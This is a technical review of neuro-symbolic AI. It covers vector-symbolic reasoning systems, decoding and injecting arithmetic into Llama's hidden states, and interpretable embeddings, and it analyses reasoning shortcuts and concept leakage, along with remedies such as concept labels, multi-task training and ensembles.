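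Camposampiero and colleagues give an example in which numbers stand for colours. The first row is 9, 0, 9, the second is 6, 3, 9, and the third is 3, 2 and the missing picture. The addition rule binds the first two vectors in each row to add their numbers. The results for the first two rows, 9 + 0 = 9 and 6 + 3 = 9, match the third number in each, so ARLC gives the rule full confidence. For the last row the rule predicts 5, and ARLC looks for the candidate whose colour vector is most similar to the vector for 5.

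Another rule fits the first two rows. If every row contains the same three values, every row has the same total, so the third value is another row's total minus the first two values in its own row. This correctly gives 18 − 9 − 0 = 9 and 18 − 6 − 3 = 9 for the first two rows, but it gives 18 − 3 − 2 = 13 for the last. ARLC weights each rule's prediction by its confidence in the rule, so with only these two rules it would produce an even blend of 5 and 13.

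Camposampiero and colleagues try to break such ties by adding a check to the second rule. When that rule truly applies, the first column has the same total as a row. The longer version adds the difference between the two totals to its prediction, which makes the prediction wrong whenever they differ. In their example, the first column, 9 + 6 + 3, also totals 18, so the check passes and the tie remains, although they write that the check settles it. Checking the second column would have broken the tie, because 0 + 3 + 2 is only 5.

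ARLC learns a rule by filling twelve slots, binding the contents of six and unbinding the contents of the other six. Each slot holds a weighted mixture of the two known pictures in the row, five pictures from the other rows, and a neutral vector that stands for zero. With eight weights per slot, twelve slots per rule, and five rules, ARLC has only 480 adjustable numbers. If training puts all the weight in each slot on one vector, a person can read the rule as an equation, such as "first plus second". But training allows any mixture, and a slot that blends several pictures is much harder to interpret.

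The table gives the percentage of I-RAVEN puzzles that each system solved.

| Layout of the shapes | 2023 architecture | ARLC | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in the centre | 99.8 | 98.4 | 86.4 |
| Two-by-two grid | 96.2 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Three-by-three grid | 54.3 | 80.0 | 81.8 |
| Left and right | 100 | 98.7 | 83.4 |
| Above and below | 99.9 | 98.4 | 84.6 |
| One inside another | 99.6 | 98.8 | 92.8 |
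| Grid inside a shape | 67.1 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| Average | 88.1 | 92.4 | 86.5 |

ARLC had an advantage in the comparison with the 2023 architecture, because ARLC and GPT-3 received the correct attribute values, while the older system had to work from the pictures. But ARLC trained only on the two-by-two grid and still did well on other layouts.

The tests supplied the correct values, so ordinary numbers could have done the same sums. The vectors would be more useful if the values were uncertain. If a colour has a 70% probability of being 3 and a 30% probability of being 4, ARLC can store a mixture of the two codes in those proportions. Binding the mixture with the code for 2 gives 70% of the code for 5 and 30% of the code for 6 in one step. The tests did not include uncertainty of this kind.

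ARLC scores lowest on the grid layouts, where the positions of the shapes can follow rules too. In position puzzles, "adding" two pictures means filling every place that is filled in either one. If the first picture has a shape in the top left and the second has shapes in the top left and top right, the third should have shapes in the top left and top right. No arrangement of ARLC's slots can express this way of combining two sets of places.

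The design does help with new combinations of rule and attribute. Camposampiero and colleagues trained ARLC without certain pairs, such as equal steps in size, and tested it on them. It scored at least 98.6% on every pair, while an ordinary small network scored between 14.8% and 75.0%. ARLC uses the same rules for every attribute, so a rule it has learned from colours also works for sizes.

### Language models on the same puzzles

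Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning to Reason*, compared ARLC with two language models, GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, on 500 puzzles with a single central shape. They avoided the grid layouts because an earlier language model had done well on those even when given only the last row. All three systems received the attribute values as numbers. ARLC solved 98.4% of the puzzles, GPT-4 93.2% and Llama-3 85.0%.

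The language models' scores depended heavily on how the researchers prompted them. GPT-4 solved 56.0% of the problems when it had to consider all the attributes at once and pick a candidate. It reached 93.2% when it predicted one attribute at a time and the researchers took a majority vote over seven attempts.

Arithmetic rules caused most of the remaining errors. With this method, GPT-4 predicted the right value for 73.6% of them and Llama-3 for 45.0%, compared with 99.9% for ARLC. Nearly half of GPT-4's errors (32 of 68) matched a simpler rule that it could have inferred from part of the grid, such as a constant value in the last row.

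Hersche and colleagues then made the puzzles larger, with three rows of ten pictures and values up to 999. On the arithmetic rules, GPT-4's score fell to 8.4% and Llama-3's to 0.4%. ARLC scored 61.6% with learned rules and 99.5% with rules programmed by hand. The learned version was trained only on values below 50, and the researchers prepared it for larger ones by giving it a longer codebook, without retraining. They could do this only because they knew what the vectors stood for. Since the learned rules scored lower than the programmed ones, ARLC had probably learned approximations or was choosing the wrong rule in some puzzles.

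The language models were instructed to return only the missing numbers, so they had to add as many as nine numbers without writing out any steps. The version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and both models are now several generations old, so these results give no reason to think current models have the same weakness.

### Changing one property of a picture

ARLC needs someone else to supply the attributes. Korchemnyi, Kovalev and Panov (2024), in *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images*, trained a system called ArSyD to find them in pictures. Writing ⊛ for Plate's convolution, it represents an object as a bundle such as

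shape⊛cylinder + colour⊛red + size⊛large + material⊛metal + ...

The vectors for the properties and their values are random, and training doesn't change them. For each property, an image network produces a weighted mixture of the value vectors in that property's codebook. A second network draws a picture from the finished bundle.

The training pictures come in pairs that differ in one property. Given a red cylinder and a blue one, the program swaps their colour vectors, and the second network must then draw the blue cylinder from the red one's altered code and the red cylinder from the blue one's. Korchemnyi and colleagues tell the program which property differs but not what its values are, so they decide which part of the code represents colour, while training determines which vector in the colour codebook represents red. To find out what the value vectors mean, someone has to draw pictures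 from them. When the researchers did this with a vector for vertical position, they got a smear across the picture at a certain height.

After training, the researchers swapped properties between random pairs of objects. In computer-drawn scenes, changing the colour, size or material generally worked, but changing the position caused problems in the redrawn picture. With flat shapes, changing the orientation also distorted the shape. This is partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an oval after a half turn, so a picture doesn't fully determine the orientation.

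To measure side effects, Korchemnyi and colleagues changed one part of the code at a time, redrew the picture, and used image classifiers to count how many of its six properties had changed. Ideally exactly one would change, and the score is the average distance from that ideal. ArSyD scored 1.88, compared with 2.74 for BetaVAE, a well-known method that tries to store each property in a single number. Changing one part of ArSyD's code therefore typically altered nearly three properties, so reserving a vector for colour evidently doesn't guarantee that it controls only colour. Some of those changes may be mistakes by the classifiers, which the researchers say strongly affect the scores. A second measure tests whether each part of the code consistently affects the same property. ArSyD did no better than BetaVAE on it, scoring 1.10 against 0.99, where lower is better.

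### One axis for each fact

InterpretE, a method for knowledge graphs, assigns meanings to vectors after training. In *Towards Interpretable Embeddings*, Jain, Domingues and colleagues start with vectors that another program has learned for the people, places and organisations in a graph. Each vector typically has a hundred or more numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular fact.

Suppose a user wants to compare scientists by birthplace and prizes. For each fact, such as "born in Europe", InterpretE trains a classifier to find a flat boundary between the vectors of people born in Europe and those of everyone else. A scientist's distance from this boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, becomes the first coordinate of a new vector. The second coordinate might come from a classifier for winning a particular prize. Each coordinate is the score of a linear probe and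 is named after the labels used to train that probe.

Jain and colleagues tested the classifiers on entries kept out of training. They measured agreement with the facts in the graph on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across vectors from five embedding methods, agreement was at least 0.99 for gender, 0.84–0.94 for continent of birth, and 0.58–0.79 for the countries where organisations are located. A measure of semantic similarity rose sharply with the new vectors. For scientists described by six major prizes, it went from 0.51–0.58 to 0.93–0.97. A rise was to be expected, because the new axes record only the facts that the researchers chose.

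The new vectors are easy to read because they omit nearly everything except the named properties. If the only axes are gender and European birth, a physicist and a footballer may have almost the same coordinates, and no decoder could then recover their professions. Jain and colleagues offer the new vectors as a complement to the originals and don't expect them to predict missing facts as well. The original model still uses its old vectors, so the named axes don't explain its predictions.

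### Doing a language model's arithmetic outside the model

Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, give a language model a readable code partway through its processing. One of their examples is "What is 910 mod 213?", which asks for the remainder of 910 divided by 213.

The model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes the question as usual until layer 17 of 32. A linear encoder then turns the last token's vector, which has 4,096 numbers, into a code of 2,048 numbers. If the encoder works perfectly, the code is

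first⊛(hundreds⊛9 + tens⊛1 + ones⊛0) + second⊛(hundreds⊛2 + tens⊛1 + ones⊛3) + type⊛modulo.

A program unbinds the problem type and each of the six digits, then compares the results with the codebook to recover "modulo", 910 and 213. It passes the numbers to an ordinary Python function, which returns 58, and encodes 58 in the same way. A linear decoder turns this code into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the program averages with Llama's original vector. Llama then continues through its remaining layers and gives its answer.

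Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained the encoder to produce the correct codes, and first trained the decoder to rebuild Llama's vectors from those codes. That wasn't enough, because Llama's later layers normally receive a vector that describes a question, and the decoder's vector describes an answer. They then trained the decoder further, rewarding it when Llama gave the right answer.

The tests covered ten kinds of problem on numbers of up to three digits. The bitwise tasks compare two numbers digit by digit in binary. The baselines were Llama with two worked examples, Llama told to reason step by step, and Llama fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a set of added weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

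| Task | Llama | Step by step | LoRA | With the outside routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 53.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 | 98.7 |
| Multiplication (last three digits) | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 95.6 |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.6 | 93.2 | 74.5 | 94.2 |
| Least common multiple (last three digits) | 2.5 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 87.3 |
| Square, then modulo | 7.0 | 32.7 | 5.5 | 58.9 |
| Bitwise AND | 2.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 91.2 |
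| Bitwise XOR | 6.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 99.4 |
| Bitwise OR | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 97.6 |
| Addition (not in training) | 100.0 | 78.8 | 46.5 | 98.2 |
| Integer division (not in training) | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 97.4 |

Dhanraj and Eliasmith report that, on the eight trained tasks, the combined system had on average 88.6% lower loss and 15.4 times as many correct answers compared with step-by-step reasoning and LoRA. Loss falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. The 15.4 is an average of ratios, so it depends mostly on tasks where a baseline scored close to zero. On bitwise XOR, for example, the ratio to step-by-step reasoning is about 90. Averaging the accuracies instead gives 90.4% for the combined system, which is about 2.9 times the 30.8% for step-by-step reasoning and 4.4 times the 20.7% for LoRA.

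Because Python did the arithmetic, these scores mainly measure how well the system reads numbers out of Llama's vector and writes the result back. Dhanraj and Eliasmith did not test a language model that could call a calculator, which would have been a more informative baseline.

The readable code makes errors easier to trace. The encoder never mistook one trained type of problem for another, and it got fewer than 2% of digits wrong at any digit position. Unless its mistakes were heavily concentrated in one task, most of the failures on "square, then modulo" must have happened after Python found the right answer. Python carries out both steps of that task, and the same method scored 83.0% on it with Llama 3.2 1B, a model about an eighth of the size. The difficulty therefore probably lies in how the larger model's later layers handle the vector that the decoder writes. Dhanraj and Eliasmith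 suggest instead that the task is harder because it takes two steps.

The encoder's success also shows that Llama's vector contains the two numbers and the operation in a form that a linear map can separate. As with any probe, this doesn't show that Llama uses them in that form. Dhanraj's (2025) thesis, *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, replaced the linear encoder with a small transformer and cut the number of wrong digits in every three from about 0.5 to 0.05. The new encoder is more accurate, but it worked best at layers 1 and 2, where Llama has barely begun to process the question, so it may be doing much of the analysis itself.

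### What the designer has to know in advance

All these systems depend on people to choose the concepts. The 2023 architecture for Raven's matrices needed a complete set of rules. ARLC can learn rules, but only for attributes that its designers have listed. ArSyD needs the number of properties, which is easy to supply for computer-drawn cylinders but hard for photographs. Korchemnyi and colleagues point out that one could describe a face by its hairstyle and nose shape, or describe the nose itself by the angles of its outline. Their experiments on photographs of celebrities were preliminary.

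InterpretE's users can base its axes on any facts that are common enough in the graph to train a classifier. Jain and colleagues asked the language model Mistral-7B to suggest axes, but its answers were inconsistent, so they chose facts by counting how often each relation occurred.

A system with a fixed list of problem types also needs to detect questions that fall outside it. Dhanraj and Eliasmith's program intervenes in Llama only when the decoded problem type has a similarity of at least 0.8 to one in the codebook. In one example, a question about integer division matched "modulo" best, but the similarity was only 0.57, so the program did not intervene. Nor did it intervene on any test question about philosophy, history or five other non-mathematical topics. This is why accuracy on the two untrained tasks stayed close to Llama's own, while LoRA made it much worse.

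A question that closely resembles a familiar one would be a harder test. The code has places for only two numbers, so it has no place for the 1000 in "932 times 152 mod 1000", and the multiplication routine always keeps the last three digits. If someone asked for 932 times 152 mod 700, the routine would return 664 instead of the correct answer, 264, unless the program detected that the question was unfamiliar.

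### Training a network that binds

Plate's convolution at first worked poorly in networks that learn from examples. In *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021), Ganesan, Gao and colleagues tried to use it to choose the right labels for an item from a very long list. With the standard method, their networks did no better than guessing.

Unbinding was part of the problem. Convolution multiplies the strength of each frequency in one vector by its strength in the other. Suppose a role has strengths of 0.1 and 2 at two frequencies. Binding multiplies the filler's strengths at those frequencies by 0.1 and 2, and Plate's approximate inverse does so again, so the filler comes back at 0.01 and 4 times its original strength. The exact inverse restores the filler but amplifies any noise at the weaker frequency.

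Ganesan and colleagues solved this by dividing each frequency by its own strength before using the vector. This makes every strength 1, so Plate's inverse is exact and doesn't amplify noise. With the standard method, they had found it difficult to use more than ten bindings in one vector, but the adjustment let them use up to a hundred times as many.

They also had to change the network's training objective. Each item's target was a bundle that recorded whether each label on the list applied. Training the network to match this target number by number failed, because bundling so many labels fills the target with noise, which the network was then being trained to reproduce. Training succeeded when they scored the network on whether unbinding its output returned the right labels. The output layer could then be up to 99.55% smaller than an ordinary one, often with similar or better accuracy,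 though the method still performed poorly on the longest list, of 670,000 labels. Dhanraj and Eliasmith's encoder did learn by matching its target number by number, but its codes bundle only seven digits and labels.

*A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture* (Alam, Oberle and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler kind of binding, which multiplies two vectors position by position and unbinds them by division. The starting vectors have few values near zero, because dividing by a tiny number would make the result unstable. In a chain of up to 25 bindings, division recovered each earlier vector with a similarity of 1, while the similarity fell with Plate's method and other approximate methods. Bundling still adds noise, as in the other methods.

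These methods use random codebooks, which lack the useful similarities between learned vectors. In *Sutra*, Leonhart (2026) tested whether binding also works on vectors from existing language models, which tend to point in similar directions. With eight pairs in a bundle and a codebook of 84 words, multiplying position by position recovered between 2.5% and 87.5% of the fillers, depending on the model. Assigning each role its own random rotation recovered all of them. The rotations were much less reliable for nested structures, in which each recovered filler serves as the role for the next step. Accuracy fell to chance by eight levels of nesting.

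### Whether people understand these systems better

The designers of these systems can name the parts and call this interpretability, but none of the measurements in the four studies cited here involved a person trying to understand the system. Camposampiero and colleagues say that ARLC is easier to interpret than its predecessor because it has one set of rules for all three rows, where the older model had three sets. That is a reasonable argument, but they measured accuracy. Dhanraj and Eliasmith measured accuracy and loss, Korchemnyi and colleagues used image classifiers, and Jain and colleagues compared their axes with facts in the graph.

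People can read a rule and still not know what it will do. ARLC's longer rule is ordinary addition and subtraction, written out in full, but its designers misjudged how it would behave on the eight numbers in their example.

Jain and colleagues cite a study by Simhi and colleagues that used human raters to check whether named concepts matched the content of a language model's vectors. The names need to be accurate, but accuracy doesn't show that they help anyone understand the system. A stronger test would give one group of people the decoded steps for a set of problems and a second group only the questions and final answers, then ask both groups to predict the system's next answer or find the cause of an error. If the first group did better, the decoded steps would have improved their understanding.

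Dhanraj and Eliasmith's system would suit this test well because its routine uses the same digits a person can read. If the code contains 919 when the number in the question was 910, the reason for a wrong answer is obvious. The code would help much less with "square, then modulo", where the routine probably gets the right result but Llama fails to output it.

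## Tests of whether learned symbols mean what their labels say

Dhanraj and Eliasmith showed their encoder the correct digits during training, so they could expect its code for 9 to stand for 9. Such labels are expensive, and many neuro-symbolic models learn from final answers alone. In these models, a network predicts named symbols from the input, fixed rules turn the symbols into an answer, and training corrects the network only when the answer is wrong. If the wrong symbols can also produce the right answers, the network may learn to use them, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

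### The car that calls a pedestrian a red light

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. A network sets three yes-or-no symbols from a camera picture, for red light, green light and pedestrian. The rule is to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the training pictures are labelled only "stop" or "go". A network that switches on "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian still gets every label right, because both symbols lead to "stop". More pictures wouldn't correct this, even if they covered every combination of lights and pedestrians.

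The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the symbols. An ambulance with the same network and an extra rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency would treat a pedestrian as a red light and drive on. Formal checks don't catch this either. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is on, but that proof doesn't protect pedestrians if the network never switches the symbol on for them. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such guarantees cover what the user wanted only if the system's symbols have the meanings the user intended.

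They also give an extreme case in which a network is given three pictures of digits and trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule perfectly by classifying every picture as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

### Counting the readings that fit the data

In small cases, we can list every shortcut. Suppose a network reads pictures of digits one at a time and is trained only on the sums of three pairs: 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. If it reads the 0 as some digit a, then to get the sums right, it must read the 1 as 1 − a, the 2 as 2 − a and the 3 as 3 + a. Since 1 − a can't be negative, a must be 0 or 1. Every digit is right when a = 0, so the only shortcut is a = 1, where the network reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and gets every digit wrong but all three sums right.

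Training the network on products as well as sums removes the shortcut, because 0 × 2 = 0, but the shortcut treats both digits as 1 and gives 1 × 1 = 1. Labeling any one of the four digits would also remove it, because that would fix a. Training on products alone would not be enough, because 2 appears only in 0 × 2 = 0, so the network could assign it any value.

The general test uses two functions. Let g be the true symbols for a training example, β the rules that turn symbols into an answer, and α the function that describes how the network reads the true symbols. A reading fits the data if

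β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

One reading that passes is correct, and all the others are shortcuts.

The number of readings that fit the answers grows quickly if the network reads the whole input at once, because it can then mistake one combination of symbols for another. If M combinations lead to the same answer, the network can read each of them as any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities. For example, suppose the task is to tell whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s. Four of the eight combinations lead to each answer, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 readings fit. If the network must read each bit separately in the same way, only the correct reading fits. It must read 0 as 0 because 000 has an even number of 1s, and it must then read 1 as 1 because 001 has an odd number.

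Marconato and colleagues also counted readings for BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts. For the actions "move forward" and "stop" alone, the number is 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰, or about 10⁶⁹¹. This count doesn't measure how likely a shortcut is, because it doesn't show which reading a model will learn. Moreover, *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) points out that some shortcuts are the same failure under different labels.

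*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a proof that if only the correct reading fits, any model that predicts the answers perfectly must also have the correct symbols. The proof assumes that each input determines its true symbols, that those symbols determine the answer, and that the model can't improve its predictions by splitting probability between symbols that lead to different answers. Another result is that if several combinations of symbols lead to the same answer and nothing restricts the network, a model can predict every answer correctly with arbitrarily bad symbols.

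Checking whether a realistic task is free of shortcuts is hard. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) shows that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A program called countrss instead estimates the number of shortcuts by turning the question into a logical formula and estimating how many solutions the formula has.

### How often trained models take shortcuts

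In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested three ways of joining a network to rules. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of each answer from the probabilities of the symbols, while the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks penalise a network when its symbols break the rules. For each method, they collected 30 models that fitted the answers almost perfectly. On the three-bit task, all of the models had learned a shortcut. On sums of two handwritten digits, the share was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks, although the training data included all 100 pairs of digits. When the models had to read each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

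Separate reading isn't enough if the data leave out too many combinations. The next task used only 16 of the 100 pairs, which gave these sums:

- even digits: 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8
- odd digits: 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9

If the network reads 6 as t, it must read 0 as 6 − t, 4 as 10 − t, 8 as 2 + t and 2 as 8 − t. These are all digits only when t is between 1 and 6, so the even group has six possible readings. The odd group also has six, making 36 in total. Marconato and colleagues give 49, but a seventh reading in either group would need a number below 0 or above 9. In one of the 36, the network gets every sum right but every digit wrong, reading 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 and 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 as 6, 8, 0, 2, 4.

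The F1 score penalizes both missed and false detections and is 100 for a perfect model. Without any remedy, the models had F1 scores between 85.1 and 99.3 on the sums but at most 0.3 on the digits.

On the real driving scenes, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Shortcuts probably don't explain all of the low concept score, since even a network trained directly on the concept labels scored only 60.3. Some of the concept labels, such as those for left turns, were poor.

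These studies show that shortcuts are easy to produce in tasks that allow them, but not how common shortcuts are in deployed systems, which Marconato and colleagues consider difficult to estimate. The problem is worse for models that learn their rules as well as their symbols, because wrong symbols can then combine with wrong rules. Concept labels can make such a model's symbols accurate and still leave its rules wrong.

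### Extra information in a symbol's value

A symbol can be misleading even when its name is right. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines a concept bottleneck model as one that first predicts a list of named concepts and then predicts its answer from that list. Training usually includes labels for the concepts, so the names tend to be roughly right. But the model's value for each concept is a number such as 0.83, and small differences between these numbers can carry information beyond the named concept, which is called concept leakage.

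*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people in photographs as male or female, and whose value for "young" also encodes whether a basketball team's name is visible. The value might be, say, 0.9 when the name is visible and 0.8 when it isn't. A person would read both values as "young", but the model uses the difference to predict "male".

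Leakage also makes a model harder to correct by hand. If someone replaces the 0.9 with 1, the hidden information disappears and the answers may get worse, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes. The paper treats leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from the true concepts.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs using two scores. The first is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the concept's true value does. The second takes the information that a pair of predictions share and subtracts whatever the true values of those concepts already have in common. Both are zero if the predictions contain nothing beyond the concepts themselves.

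| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic version | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based version | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The study trained each design only once for this comparison, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The energy-based version has a leakage score near zero because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Its concepts therefore don't explain its answers, so a low leakage score alone is a poor guide to interpretability. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of their own leakage measure depended on which classifier they used to calculate it.

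One remedy, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to round every concept to yes or no before predicting the answer. Rounding removes the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 and needs no further labels. However, if the list of concepts is incomplete, the information that rounding removes may be what makes the answers accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models have a side channel that bypasses their concepts, and that accuracy can fall substantially without it. Rounding also doesn't help against reasoning shortcuts, since a network that labels a pedestrian as a red light may already output a value close to 1 for "red light".

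### Remedies for shortcuts and the labels they need

The most direct remedy is to have people label some of the concepts. In the task with 16 pairs, labelling only the 4s and 9s should be enough, because each label fixes the meaning of its whole group. Marconato and colleagues tried this alone and with two remedies that need no labels. One was reconstruction, in which a second network must redraw the input from the symbols and a separate description of the handwriting style. The other was a penalty that encourages the network to use all the digits about equally often. The table gives the F1 scores on the digits.

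| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Equal use | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and reconstruction | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and equal use | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Digit labels alone helped surprisingly little. Only the correct reading fits both the sums and the labels, so a model that fit all its training data would have learned that reading, but these models evidently didn't fit the labels. The researchers had chosen the training settings for accuracy on the sums, which may have given the labels too little weight.

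Reconstruction prevents the network from using one symbol for two different digits, which reduces the possible readings of the three-bit task from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. But it fails because the reading that exchanges even and odd digits still gives each digit its own symbol, so the second network can learn to draw a 0 whenever it receives a 5. This reading also meets both conditions that Lorello and Lippi propose in *The Challenge of Learning Symbolic Representations*: different things should never share a symbol, and each thing should ideally have only one.

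Training on several tasks that share the same concepts worked much better. When trained only on the three sums from the earlier example, all three methods had digit scores of 0.0. With products alone, the scores ranged from 37.6 to 78.1, and the models that scored highest still never recognised a 2, which the products don't determine. With sums and products together, all three methods scored at least 98.3. People have to supply answers for the second task, but they don't have to label the digits.

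The second task has to be well chosen. In an example from Marconato and colleagues' overview, the data are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the second task is to say whether the first digit is larger. A network can still read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and answer both tasks correctly.

On the driving scenes, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. They also take a lot of work to produce, since 16,000 training pictures with 21 concepts each need 336,000 labels. Language models that can process pictures could supply the labels instead, but Marra and colleagues warn that a model trained on those labels may inherit the language models' errors.

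Prototypes need far fewer labels. The network learns to place each picture near a few labelled examples of the same concept. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) argues that one labelled image per digit can be enough to identify the correct reading, and *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports very good results from prototypes on difficult benchmarks. The method assumes that pictures of the same concept form a cluster, which is more plausible for handwritten digits than for street scenes. Researchers had tried four of the ten kinds of remedy in the overview by Marconato and colleagues on the driving scenes, including concept labels and prototypes, and none of the four removed every shortcut.

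### Models that report uncertainty about their concepts

If nothing in the training data favours one reading over another, a model can at least split its probability between them. For a picture of a pedestrian, the car's network could give 50% each to "pedestrian only" and "red light only". *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) treats such an even split as the ideal.

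Many neuro-symbolic models can't represent this split because they give each symbol an independent probability. If "pedestrian" and "red light" each have a 50% probability, independence implies a 25% chance that neither is present, which the rules turn into a 25% chance of "go". Training penalises that error, so the network becomes confident in one reading. Marra and colleagues point out that designers choose to assume independence and that neuro-symbolic AI doesn't require it.

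BEARS avoids the problem by training several networks, usually five to ten, to give the right answers with different symbols, then averaging their predictions. If one network labels pedestrians as red lights and another labels red lights as pedestrians, the averaged prediction is uncertain about both but stays confident about green lights. NeSyDM gets a similar effect from a single diffusion model, which fills in the symbols step by step so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, BEARS made models better able to identify their unreliable concepts, and NeSyDM did as well or better.

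Neither method removes the shortcuts, but both work without concept labels and show where labels would be most useful, which reduces the number needed. Agreement between networks doesn't prove that a concept is right. In the experiment with three sums, the digit scores averaged 0.0 over ten runs, so separately trained networks can all get the same digits wrong.

### Finding out what a symbol refers to

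Even a model that trains without concept labels needs some for testing. Naming a symbol "red light" doesn't establish that it detects red lights, because it might respond to pedestrians instead. To find out, testers have to show the network labeled images that contain one but not the other and record which symbols activate.

The result also shows whether renaming the symbols can repair the model. If the network has exchanged the two symbols, swapping their names corrects every explanation and makes the ambulance rule safe. If it uses "red light" for both, renaming won't help, because a pedestrian and a red light can't be distinguished from the symbols alone.
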